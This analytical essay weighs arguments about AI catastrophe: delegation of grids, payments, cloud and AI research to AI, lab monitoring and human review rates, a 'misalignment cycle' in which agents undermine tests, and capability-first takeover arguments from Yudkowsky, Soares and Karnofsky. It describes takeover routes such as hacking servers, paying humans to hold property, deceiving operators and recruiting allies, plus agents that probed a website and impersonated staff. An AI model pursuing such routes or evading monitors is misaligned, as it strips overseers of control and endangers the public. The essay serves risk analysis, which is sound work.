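### Shared failures that people recovered from

Large shared failures have already happened in ordinary software, and people recovered from them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to restart many machines in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, often one computer at a time. By the end of the month nearly all were working again. Delta Air Lines took days longer to recover than its rivals, partly because the software that matched crews to flights couldn't keep up with the changes.

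*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a cluster of outages from 11 to 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 11th because of a hidden defect in a network fix. On the 13th, a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. The government and the affected companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

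AI may have contributed indirectly in one case, the NSA outage. The US director of national intelligence blamed it on urgent security patching after flaws were discovered, with AI's help, in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. A wave of AI-discovered flaws could thus become a shared trigger for failure by leading thousands of organisations to rush changes to critical software in the same week, even if no AI system controls that software.

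Recovery depended on people and equipment outside the failed systems. CrowdStrike's engineers could identify and withdraw the bad file, and technicians could reach the machines and knew how to repair them. Apple and Linux computers kept running because the update was only for Windows. Air traffic control could stop safely. The FAA kept aircraft on the ground "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* reported that the agency expected service to be normal two days later. An electricity grid can't be stopped safely, because the loss of power would itself be the disaster.

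These recoveries are good evidence that a large failure of shared software need not spiral out of control. They are weaker evidence about a society that has delegated much more, because firms there might no longer employ technicians like those who repaired the damage in 2024. They also don't test Christiano's argument about influence-seeking, which is about systems that would try to prevent their own removal, because CrowdStrike's faulty file did nothing to stop people from deleting it.

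## The view that handing over a few critical functions is enough

On this view, AI could cause a catastrophe without running most of the economy. Authority over a few critical functions would be enough, because so much else depends on them. For example, a national grid control room needs only a small team of engineers on each shift. If an AI system replaced them all, it would control a whole country's electricity, but national statistics on AI use would barely change.

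Evidence that most firms use AI cautiously therefore does little to refute this view. But the view requires great delegation depth, because someone has to give an AI system real authority over something that its owner has strong reasons to guard.

### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control of it: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. For the grid system, access was the data link to the breakers, and permissions were the right to send commands over it.

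An AI that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand works in a highly critical setting but may have neither that link nor that right. An AI that books meeting rooms may have many permissions but nothing critical to use them on. The danger arises when one system has all three, so the number of AI systems in the power industry would be a poor measure of it.

An AI system can also have more authority than its formal permissions suggest, as when the engineer has only thirty seconds to veto each order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, warns that effective control may shift between operators, AI systems and attackers when a system is under stress. One cause is automation bias, operators' tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and not step in when it is wrong.

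The test doesn't consider how long a disruption would last. A system could have all three features, and its owner could still switch it off and restore service within an hour. Judging whether a chokepoint could cause a catastrophe also requires knowing how long people can manage without the service it provides.

### Four civilian chokepoints

Past outages give a fair idea of how long people can manage without a critical service. There is much less public evidence on how much authority AI holds. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids, finance and cloud platforms as critical settings, but don't estimate AI's authority in any of them.

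Nearly everything else depends on electricity dispatch, the job of the grid control room. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains stopped, shops couldn't take cards, and mobile networks failed as the batteries at their masts ran down. Operators restored nearly all the supply by the next morning. A longer failure in cold weather is far more dangerous. In February 2021 millions of people in Texas lost power during a winter storm, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from the cold.

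Grid operators have used automatic controls for decades, and conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. The established use of machine learning is to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, which counts as advice on the scale of delegation depth. It is hard to tell from public information whether any large operator has gone much further.

Payment systems move money between banks, and clearing houses guarantee trades between buyers and sellers. Wages, rents and orders for supplies depend on them. International standards require the most important systems to be able to resume within two hours of a disruption, a rough guide to how long an interruption regulators think finance can tolerate. Households can last longer if they have cash. When a fault stopped the euro area's main settlement system for much of 27 February 2025, payments were late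 but no crisis followed.

Banks give AI real authority in one part of the payment system, letting machine learning models decline suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second without human approval. But each decision affects only one payment, and the customer can call the bank about it. These models also don't control whether payments between banks go through, because final settlement follows fixed rules.

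Cloud platforms rent out computing power and storage, and their customers include banks, hospitals and governments. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of sites and apps for around 15 hours. Two automated processes had interfered with each other while updating the same address records, and engineers had to fix the fault by hand. Neither process needed to be intelligent to cause the disruption. Nobody knows how well a rich country would cope with weeks of such disruption, because it has never happened.

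AI probably has more authority in software than in electricity or settlement, since AI agents already write and test large amounts of code. In 2025 Microsoft introduced an agent that diagnoses faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them, with or without human approval depending on the customer's settings. Software updates also reach many organisations at once, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

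Communications networks connect emergency services to the public and engineers to the equipment they repair. In July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its network for about a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. Some emergency calls failed, and debit card payments stopped across the country because the payment network depended on Rogers. The company's engineers had trouble reaching their equipment because their management tools ran over the network that had failed.

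Telecoms companies openly want their networks to be more autonomous. An industry body, the TM Forum, grades networks from manual operation to full autonomy, and China Mobile set a goal of reaching the second-highest grade by 2025. A target like this shows what a company intends, and the company can meet much of it with ordinary rule-based automation.

From what is publicly known, AI mostly advises or holds narrow authority in these four functions, which is some way short of running them without people. But the evidence is too patchy to rule out exceptions, and on this view a few exceptions could be enough for misalignment to cause a catastrophe.

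### AI research

AI research is an unusual chokepoint because people could do without it for years. It is important because other organizations use the models it produces. An agent that helps to train a new model could affect every bank and grid operator that later installs the model, without having access to any of them. Stix and colleagues class AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with critical national infrastructure and the military.

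There are also much better figures for delegation in AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how companies are passing this work to AI agents they run internally, and divides the process into three parts.

| Part | What it includes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code, preparing training data, supplying the reward signals that models learn from | Claude writes over 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase |
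| Review | Checking the quality of agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour | AI monitors do most of the watching, and people examine a small selection of what the monitors flag |
| Decisions | Choosing what to research, and approving steps such as large training runs and releases | People set the high-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions |

Pistillo and colleagues would call the handoff complete when no human remains in any of the three critical functions. They report that leading companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

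#### Execution

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, counting lines that the company could attribute to Claude. This share measures who writes the code, but an engineer who specifies a change, checks it and can reject it still has authority over it.

A better measure is the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude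 now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured, and about 30,000 agents are working at any one time.

On the scale of delegation depth, most of that 26% would be close to "acts after approval", because a person approves what the agent produces, even though it takes many small actions alone. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and used a Claude model to judge how automated its own use of Claude was in each one. Grading errors could change the 26% considerably, though they probably wouldn't account for most of the rise.

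The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the speedup (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other people can't fully check the conclusion.

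#### Review

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand. People examine about 50 of these, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about one in a million of the transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. Software also screens each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000.

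The one-in-a-million figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers only dedicated safety reviews and leaves out the code and results that engineers read in their ordinary work. It is also not obvious how many transcripts people should read, since 50 might be plenty if the monitors choose them well, but even 50,000 might be too few if the monitors share the agents' blind spots.

The most important measure is how many real problems get through, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers that measures this. They suggest planting flaws and counting how many the whole process misses. Airport security in the United States already does something similar by adding fake weapon images to screeners' X-ray displays.

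A problem can continue for hours after a monitor catches it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't end the run for another two and a half hours. Human reviewers are also few, so a surge of flags could overwhelm them. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

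#### Decisions

The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. The report's evidence doesn't support this. An agent can lead a coding task without having any say in whether the company releases the finished model, and Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced of the three parts, with senior staff and safety committees still making the consequential go/no-go decisions.

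An experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that agents could take on some of these decisions. Claude agents studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

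Another Anthropic test assessed judgement more directly. Researchers collected 129 moments when someone had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

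Companies have a strong incentive to keep delegating because the remaining human steps limit how fast a project can go. If human steps take up a tenth of a project's time, infinitely fast AI for everything else would make the project at most ten times faster. Halving the time spent on human steps would raise that limit to twenty times. Each human step removed therefore raises the limit by more than the one before. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

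People might also keep the right to decide but use it less and less. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option unaided, but it is a reason to check whether people evaluate decisions before approving them.

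### How misalignment could pass to successor models

Suppose a company's agents have learned to prioritize good test results over doing what their developers want. The company uses them to prepare training data for its next model and to help run the tests meant to reveal its faults. The agents could influence the training so that the new model shares their misalignment, and could undermine the tests so that nobody notices. Because the results look good, the company gives the new model the same jobs and more authority, and that model then helps build the next one. Each generation inherits the misalignment and is better able than the last to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle.

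Their version mostly involves agents that work against their developers. A fault might also spread by accident, which would require less of the agents. Anthropic similarly warns in *When AI builds itself* that the rare misalignment in its models today could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

Some evidence supports parts of the cycle. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also cite incidents in which companies' internal agents tried to break into government websites and other firms' systems. These findings are good reasons to doubt that developers would always catch a misaligned agent. But they don't show one model passing its misalignment to the next, and Pistillo and colleagues present the cycle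 as an illustration.

Many arguments about AI research concern an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the misalignment cycle doesn't depend on one. Agents already do much of the work of building models, and companies regularly replace their models, so a fault could spread through several generations at an ordinary pace. An intelligence explosion would make this worse by giving people less time to notice the fault. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment makes it necessary to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight.

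This explains how misalignment could spread without superintelligence, but not how it would cause a catastrophe. A laboratory full of misaligned agents harms the public only if its models have authority elsewhere or become able to take it. If they have been given authority over grids and banks, the argument depends on people delegating those functions too. If they take it, the argument moves towards the older picture, in which catastrophe results mainly from the AI's own abilities. Control of AI research makes a shared failure easier, but it can't replace delegation where the models are used.

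In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Redundancy and manual control

An obvious objection is that owners know which functions are chokepoints and protect them accordingly. Grid operators pay certain power stations to be able to start without outside electricity. Spain used such stations, along with power from France and Morocco, to restore its grid in April 2025. The Bank of England has a backup settlement service that runs on separate technology. A supermarket might let software take over its purchasing with little scrutiny, but a grid operator has engineers, regulators and a government asking what happens if the software fails.

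*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also points out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A government that had lost control of its grid would therefore still have the means to regain it.

The reply is convincing when people can see the failure and the backups are separate. A second control room that runs the same AI model may fail in the same way as the first. Backups are also little use if nobody knows anything is wrong. For example, a dispatch system that hid its power cuts by making them in districts with faulty meters would give engineers no reason to take over.

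This problem is severe in AI research. A company can keep its older models as an inexpensive and useful backup. To know it should go back to them, it would have to know that the newer model was misaligned, but in a misalignment cycle the newer model would appear to be an improvement.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions they will always leave to people, such as approving large training runs and deployments. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of some decisions, but by November 2026 it had not said which. Keeping people in charge of these decisions should slow companies only a little, since large training runs and major releases are rare compared with the millions of smaller actions that agents take. Giving those people information they can trust is harder, because they rely largely on evaluations, and AI agents now help create the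 tests, filter the findings and write the summaries.

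## The view that capable AI would take power without being given it

The arguments so far all start from positions that people gave to AI. On the capability-first view, what people hand over matters much less, because a sufficiently able system would get the access, money and help it needed on its own. A grid operator might refuse to use AI in its control room, but that would do little to stop a system that could steal an engineer's password or talk the engineer into running a program for it.

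This is the older picture of an AI catastrophe. Its best-known defenders have made it less dependent on superintelligence than it used to be.

### The first AI that is too powerful to correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website, they write that their concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they say their arguments don't depend on this. They have no confident view on whether AI will plateau on the way to superintelligence.

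Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a difference between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs powerful enough to create a point of no return. They argue that researchers can learn a great deal from the weak ones, but that the powerful ones will still differ in many critical ways, and someone would have to deal with all those differences in advance. They think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and wildly unrealistic in a field that trains its systems without understanding how they work. They also take little comfort from an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today, because many possible causes of that good behaviour would not lead to a good long-term outcome.

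This argument does not depend on how many jobs AI has been doing. The book's story about an AI called Sable is meant to show how little superiority a takeover would require. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about AIs "not that far beyond human-level", partly to convey that an AI adversary could be extraordinarily dangerous without rapidly becoming superintelligent. In the story, Sable's developers set it a large suite of maths problems, and the eventual catastrophe includes a global pandemic. AI in Context, which made a video version, notes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable has some abilities which the best models of the time lacked but could plausibly gain within a few years. One is reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, which would make its plans harder for people to read.

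A story can show that a sequence of events is possible, but it is poor evidence of how likely that sequence is. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Delegation may also matter more to the argument than it first appears to. An AI reaches the point of no return when people can no longer stop it, which depends on its surroundings as well as its ability. For example, a system that could not break out of an isolated laboratory might do irreversible damage if it were deployed in a thousand companies.

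### Numbers in place of superior intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a different case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog *Cold Takes* in 2022. He first summarizes Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system could out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone. He then argues that AIs roughly as capable as people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

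His calculation starts with an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training this AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

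This would only be the starting population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those humans even though they had no bodies on Earth.

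Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs coordinated against humanity and sets aside whether they would want to, so the calculation doesn't show that the copies would attack anyone. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that they coordinate, which he also uses to answer the common objection that companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. He replies that if all those AIs are on the same side, the only balance that matters is between AIs and people. As with Christiano's sudden failure, this coordination is more likely among copies of one model than among rival models.

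### Counting the copies

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their size is their number of parameters, the values set in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Suppose, with figures closer to those for recent language models, a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

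- During training, the hardware processes 30 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 million tokens a second.
- Running the model costs a third as much per token, so the same hardware could generate about 10 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second each, that is enough for a million copies.

The size of the model doesn't affect the answer, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute to train and to run. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, if people think at 380 words a minute, the figure given in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025).

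A million copies running for 100 days would do about 274,000 years of work, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. He assumed a training run that was far larger relative to the computing power needed to run the model, so his hundreds of millions don't follow just from training needing a lot of computing power.

The count also depends on what each copy has to do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models users who each need at least 35 tokens a second, and queries in which the model reads 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, according to Epoch AI's earlier article. The table applies some of these figures, one at a time, to the same hardware.

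| Assumption | What the hardware could support |
|---|---|
| Each copy writes 10 tokens a second | 1 million copies |
| Each copy writes 35 tokens a second | About 300,000 copies |
| Each copy writes 10 tokens a second, and reads 8,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes | About 110,000 copies |
| An hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens | The work of about 36,000 to 360,000 people |

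Even these figures assume that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one. Chips are often less efficient at running models, because long documents strain their memory, and Epoch AI assumed that only 5% to 30% of the theoretical computing power would be used. But AI companies own far more hardware than they use for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

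Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Karnofsky's population therefore no longer looks far-fetched, although he imagined one developer reusing the computing power from one training run, and these chips belong to a whole industry.

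A company can also use its chips to run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That speed would matter even if the copies were not superintelligent. Each could do a working week of thinking in under an hour, which is less time than most organisations would need to meet and discuss what it was doing.

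### What a copy could do in 2026

Karnofsky's comparison of AI copies with the world's workforce assumes that the copies can do any remote job, so it holds only as far as real AI systems fit that description. In 2026 they fit it closely for some work and poorly for other work. In August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

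Breaking into computers is the skill that matters most to the capability-first view, because it replaces access that people would otherwise have to grant. The evidence that AI has this skill is strong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so its developer can't switch off every copy.

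It is less clear how much a million copies add to what one copy can do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a report arguing that limits on parallel work could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Copies also share blind spots, so a million of them would bring fewer independent ideas than a million people.

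These limits affect some parts of a takeover more than others. Inventing a new weapon may require a long chain of discoveries, but searching a million companies' software for weaknesses can be split into a million separate jobs.

### Possible copies and copies at work

Most of these counts describe how many copies the hardware could run, but a copy can't do anything until someone starts it. It might then gain passwords, a budget and colleagues who answer its emails by, for example, handling a hospital's purchasing for a year. Karnofsky's argument therefore needs a premise about the scale of deployment, separate from the premise about how able each copy is.

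In the scenario Karnofsky expects by default, people do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. The AIs help run companies and perhaps operate robots and military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, like a population before a revolution. His later story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, follows the same order. AIs manage companies' finances, work with politicians on laws and develop military strategy, and people lose control only after this "mass deployment". Karnofsky says such wide use isn't strictly necessary, but the scenario he finds most likely includes a great deal of delegation.

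In the other situation, people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous in many ways, because the world would be full of computers with few AIs on them. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines, with little competition for the computers. To an outsider, this might look like an ordinary group of traders running financial software.

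This second scenario is the real test of the capability-first view, since nobody has delegated anything important. It is much harder for the first AI, which has to escape without allies already inside other institutions, and people who run only a few AIs can watch each one closely. Spare computing power would help it once it was out. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will keep up with the new chips or leave a glut of agents. In a glut, fewer copies would be working inside institutions, and an escaped system could rent more cheap hardware.

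### Getting money, access and trust

Intelligence and numbers do not by themselves provide resources. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a system's cognitive ability from its resources, its authority and its capacity to coordinate with others, and argue that a high test score does not directly measure danger. Many brilliant people have no power, and even a million of them might not have much if they had no money, no legal standing and no control over the buildings they lived in, especially if someone else could switch them off.

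Karnofsky accepts that an off switch would make things harder for AIs, but argues that they could find somewhere humans could not switch them off. He also describes several ways they could get what they lacked.

AIs could earn money by trading or inventing things, and pay people to rent servers and buy property for them. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything unusual. The AIs might also recruit human allies through threats or promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. They could deceive the company running them, so that its staff believed the systems were working on profitable projects while the machines actually served as a headquarters. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

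Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree with this view. They accept that operators may expand a system's access over time, that some systems may obtain more access for themselves, and that a system with no formal authority may still influence the person who has it.

This view is more plausible for some resources than for others. Renting a server is easy, and Karnofsky notes that a customer usually doesn't have to turn up in person. Raising a fortune without attracting attention is harder, because banks check who owns an account, rival traders (probably with AIs of their own) compete for the same profits, and any human helper might go to the police. AIs that earned trust by doing good work would also rely on delegation, since people would be giving them authority because of that trust. Only hacking, purchase and deception let an AI gain power that nobody meant to give it.

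AI agents have already tried deception outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. They obtained no private data. These attempts show that agents will sometimes try to take access that nobody gave them, which the capability-first view requires. But a takeover would need many such attempts to succeed before people responded. How many would depend partly on how much the AIs already controlled, so limits on delegation would make a takeover harder even if they could not rule it out.

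## The view that delegation will stay slow, partial and reversible

Sceptics of the delegation premise expect people to hand over work slowly, keep the important decisions, and take the work back when it goes badly. They can still think AI is powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who have developed the sceptical view furthest, compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy.

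*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the case for this view. "Normal" here means that AI will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that it is a tool people can and should keep under control. The essay leaves out military AI, so its argument offers little reassurance to anyone worried mainly about automated weapons.

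### Why better models don't lead straight to delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which often requires firms, laws and habits to change. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital might need years to reorganise its work around it. They add in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, so giving hundreds of millions of people access to a chatbot is not diffusion.

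Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came some 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large gains from AI to take decades too.

They think AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis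 that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

Developers also can't let a system learn by making serious mistakes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to be safe. A grid operator would face the same problem, since it can't let an AI cause repeated blackouts while learning to prevent them.

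Narayanan presented newer evidence in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). His team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely delegate those tasks to it. But if the agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, the firm can't safely delegate anything to it. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running automatically.

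This is a good reason to expect delay in control rooms, but it is less convincing for AI research, where Anthropic's delegation to Claude grew rapidly in 2026. Anthropic's researchers can often test an agent's output quickly, and they work for the company that makes the agent. If AI research is a chokepoint, one of the most important functions is also among the fastest to change.

Delegation could be slow and still end up nearly complete. Electrification took decades, but factories came to depend on electricity throughout, and their owners couldn't easily have gone back to steam. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The claim that delegation will stay partial and reversible therefore needs a separate argument about control.

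### Capability and power

That argument starts from a distinction between what an AI system can do and how much power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capability from turning into power. On the account they oppose, growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning it.

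A better model in the grid control room, for example, would gain no power over the circuit breakers until someone gave it access to them, and the operator could limit that access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend borrowing methods from safety engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and building in a safe state it returns to when something goes wrong. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.

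They don't recommend having a person approve every action, because they expect that person to become a rubber stamp or the firm to be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They thus concede that competition does push firms away from at least one kind of human control.

On the capability-first view, access doesn't depend on permission, since a capable system could steal a password. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against human attackers also work against misaligned AI, and that defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses first. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. But AI can already build working attacks on some browsers, so an organisation that hasn't fixed its software has less control over an AI's access than its formal permissions suggest. The distinction between capability and power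 is still useful, because forecasting that AI will be very capable doesn't establish that it will be very powerful.

### Work that consists of supervising AI

If machines do more of the work, people might spend more time directing and checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. In software, deciding includes working out what customers need, and delivering includes testing the product and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. AI speeds up the coding in between, which Narayanan estimates was only about a third of the work before AI. They argue that greater capability alone won't automate the other two layers.

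Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The 2025 essay likens this shift to the one in factories, where people now monitor assembly lines, deal with breakdowns and do the tasks machines can't. It predicts that market forces will drive most of the change, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

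In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't manage other AIs as well. Companies could pay people to record themselves supervising AI and then train a model on the recordings. Anthropic has already automated much of its supervision, and people examine very few of the transcripts that its AI monitors flag. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that many people will have jobs supervising AI, even as those people understand less and less of what the AI is doing.

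Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is partly that people should refuse to let deep delegation happen. In the keynote, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, and says that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. *AI as Normal Technology* describes the view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and admits that it might be wrong, especially if AI begins to improve itself. So their argument doesn't show that deep delegation will be avoided whatever people do. Their May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, recommends making society more resilient instead of restricting what AI companies can release, but notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

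### Protest, conflict and different paths

People who dislike what AI is doing to their lives may also force companies and governments to change course. Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include positive feedback, which makes the risk worse, but no negative feedback, which would counteract it.

Jedlička thinks they miss that people act on their interpretation of a technology, which can change suddenly. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause strikes long before AI could do those jobs. The European Union, China and the United States would also respond differently because they have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that they would all follow one path to global, permanent disempowerment.

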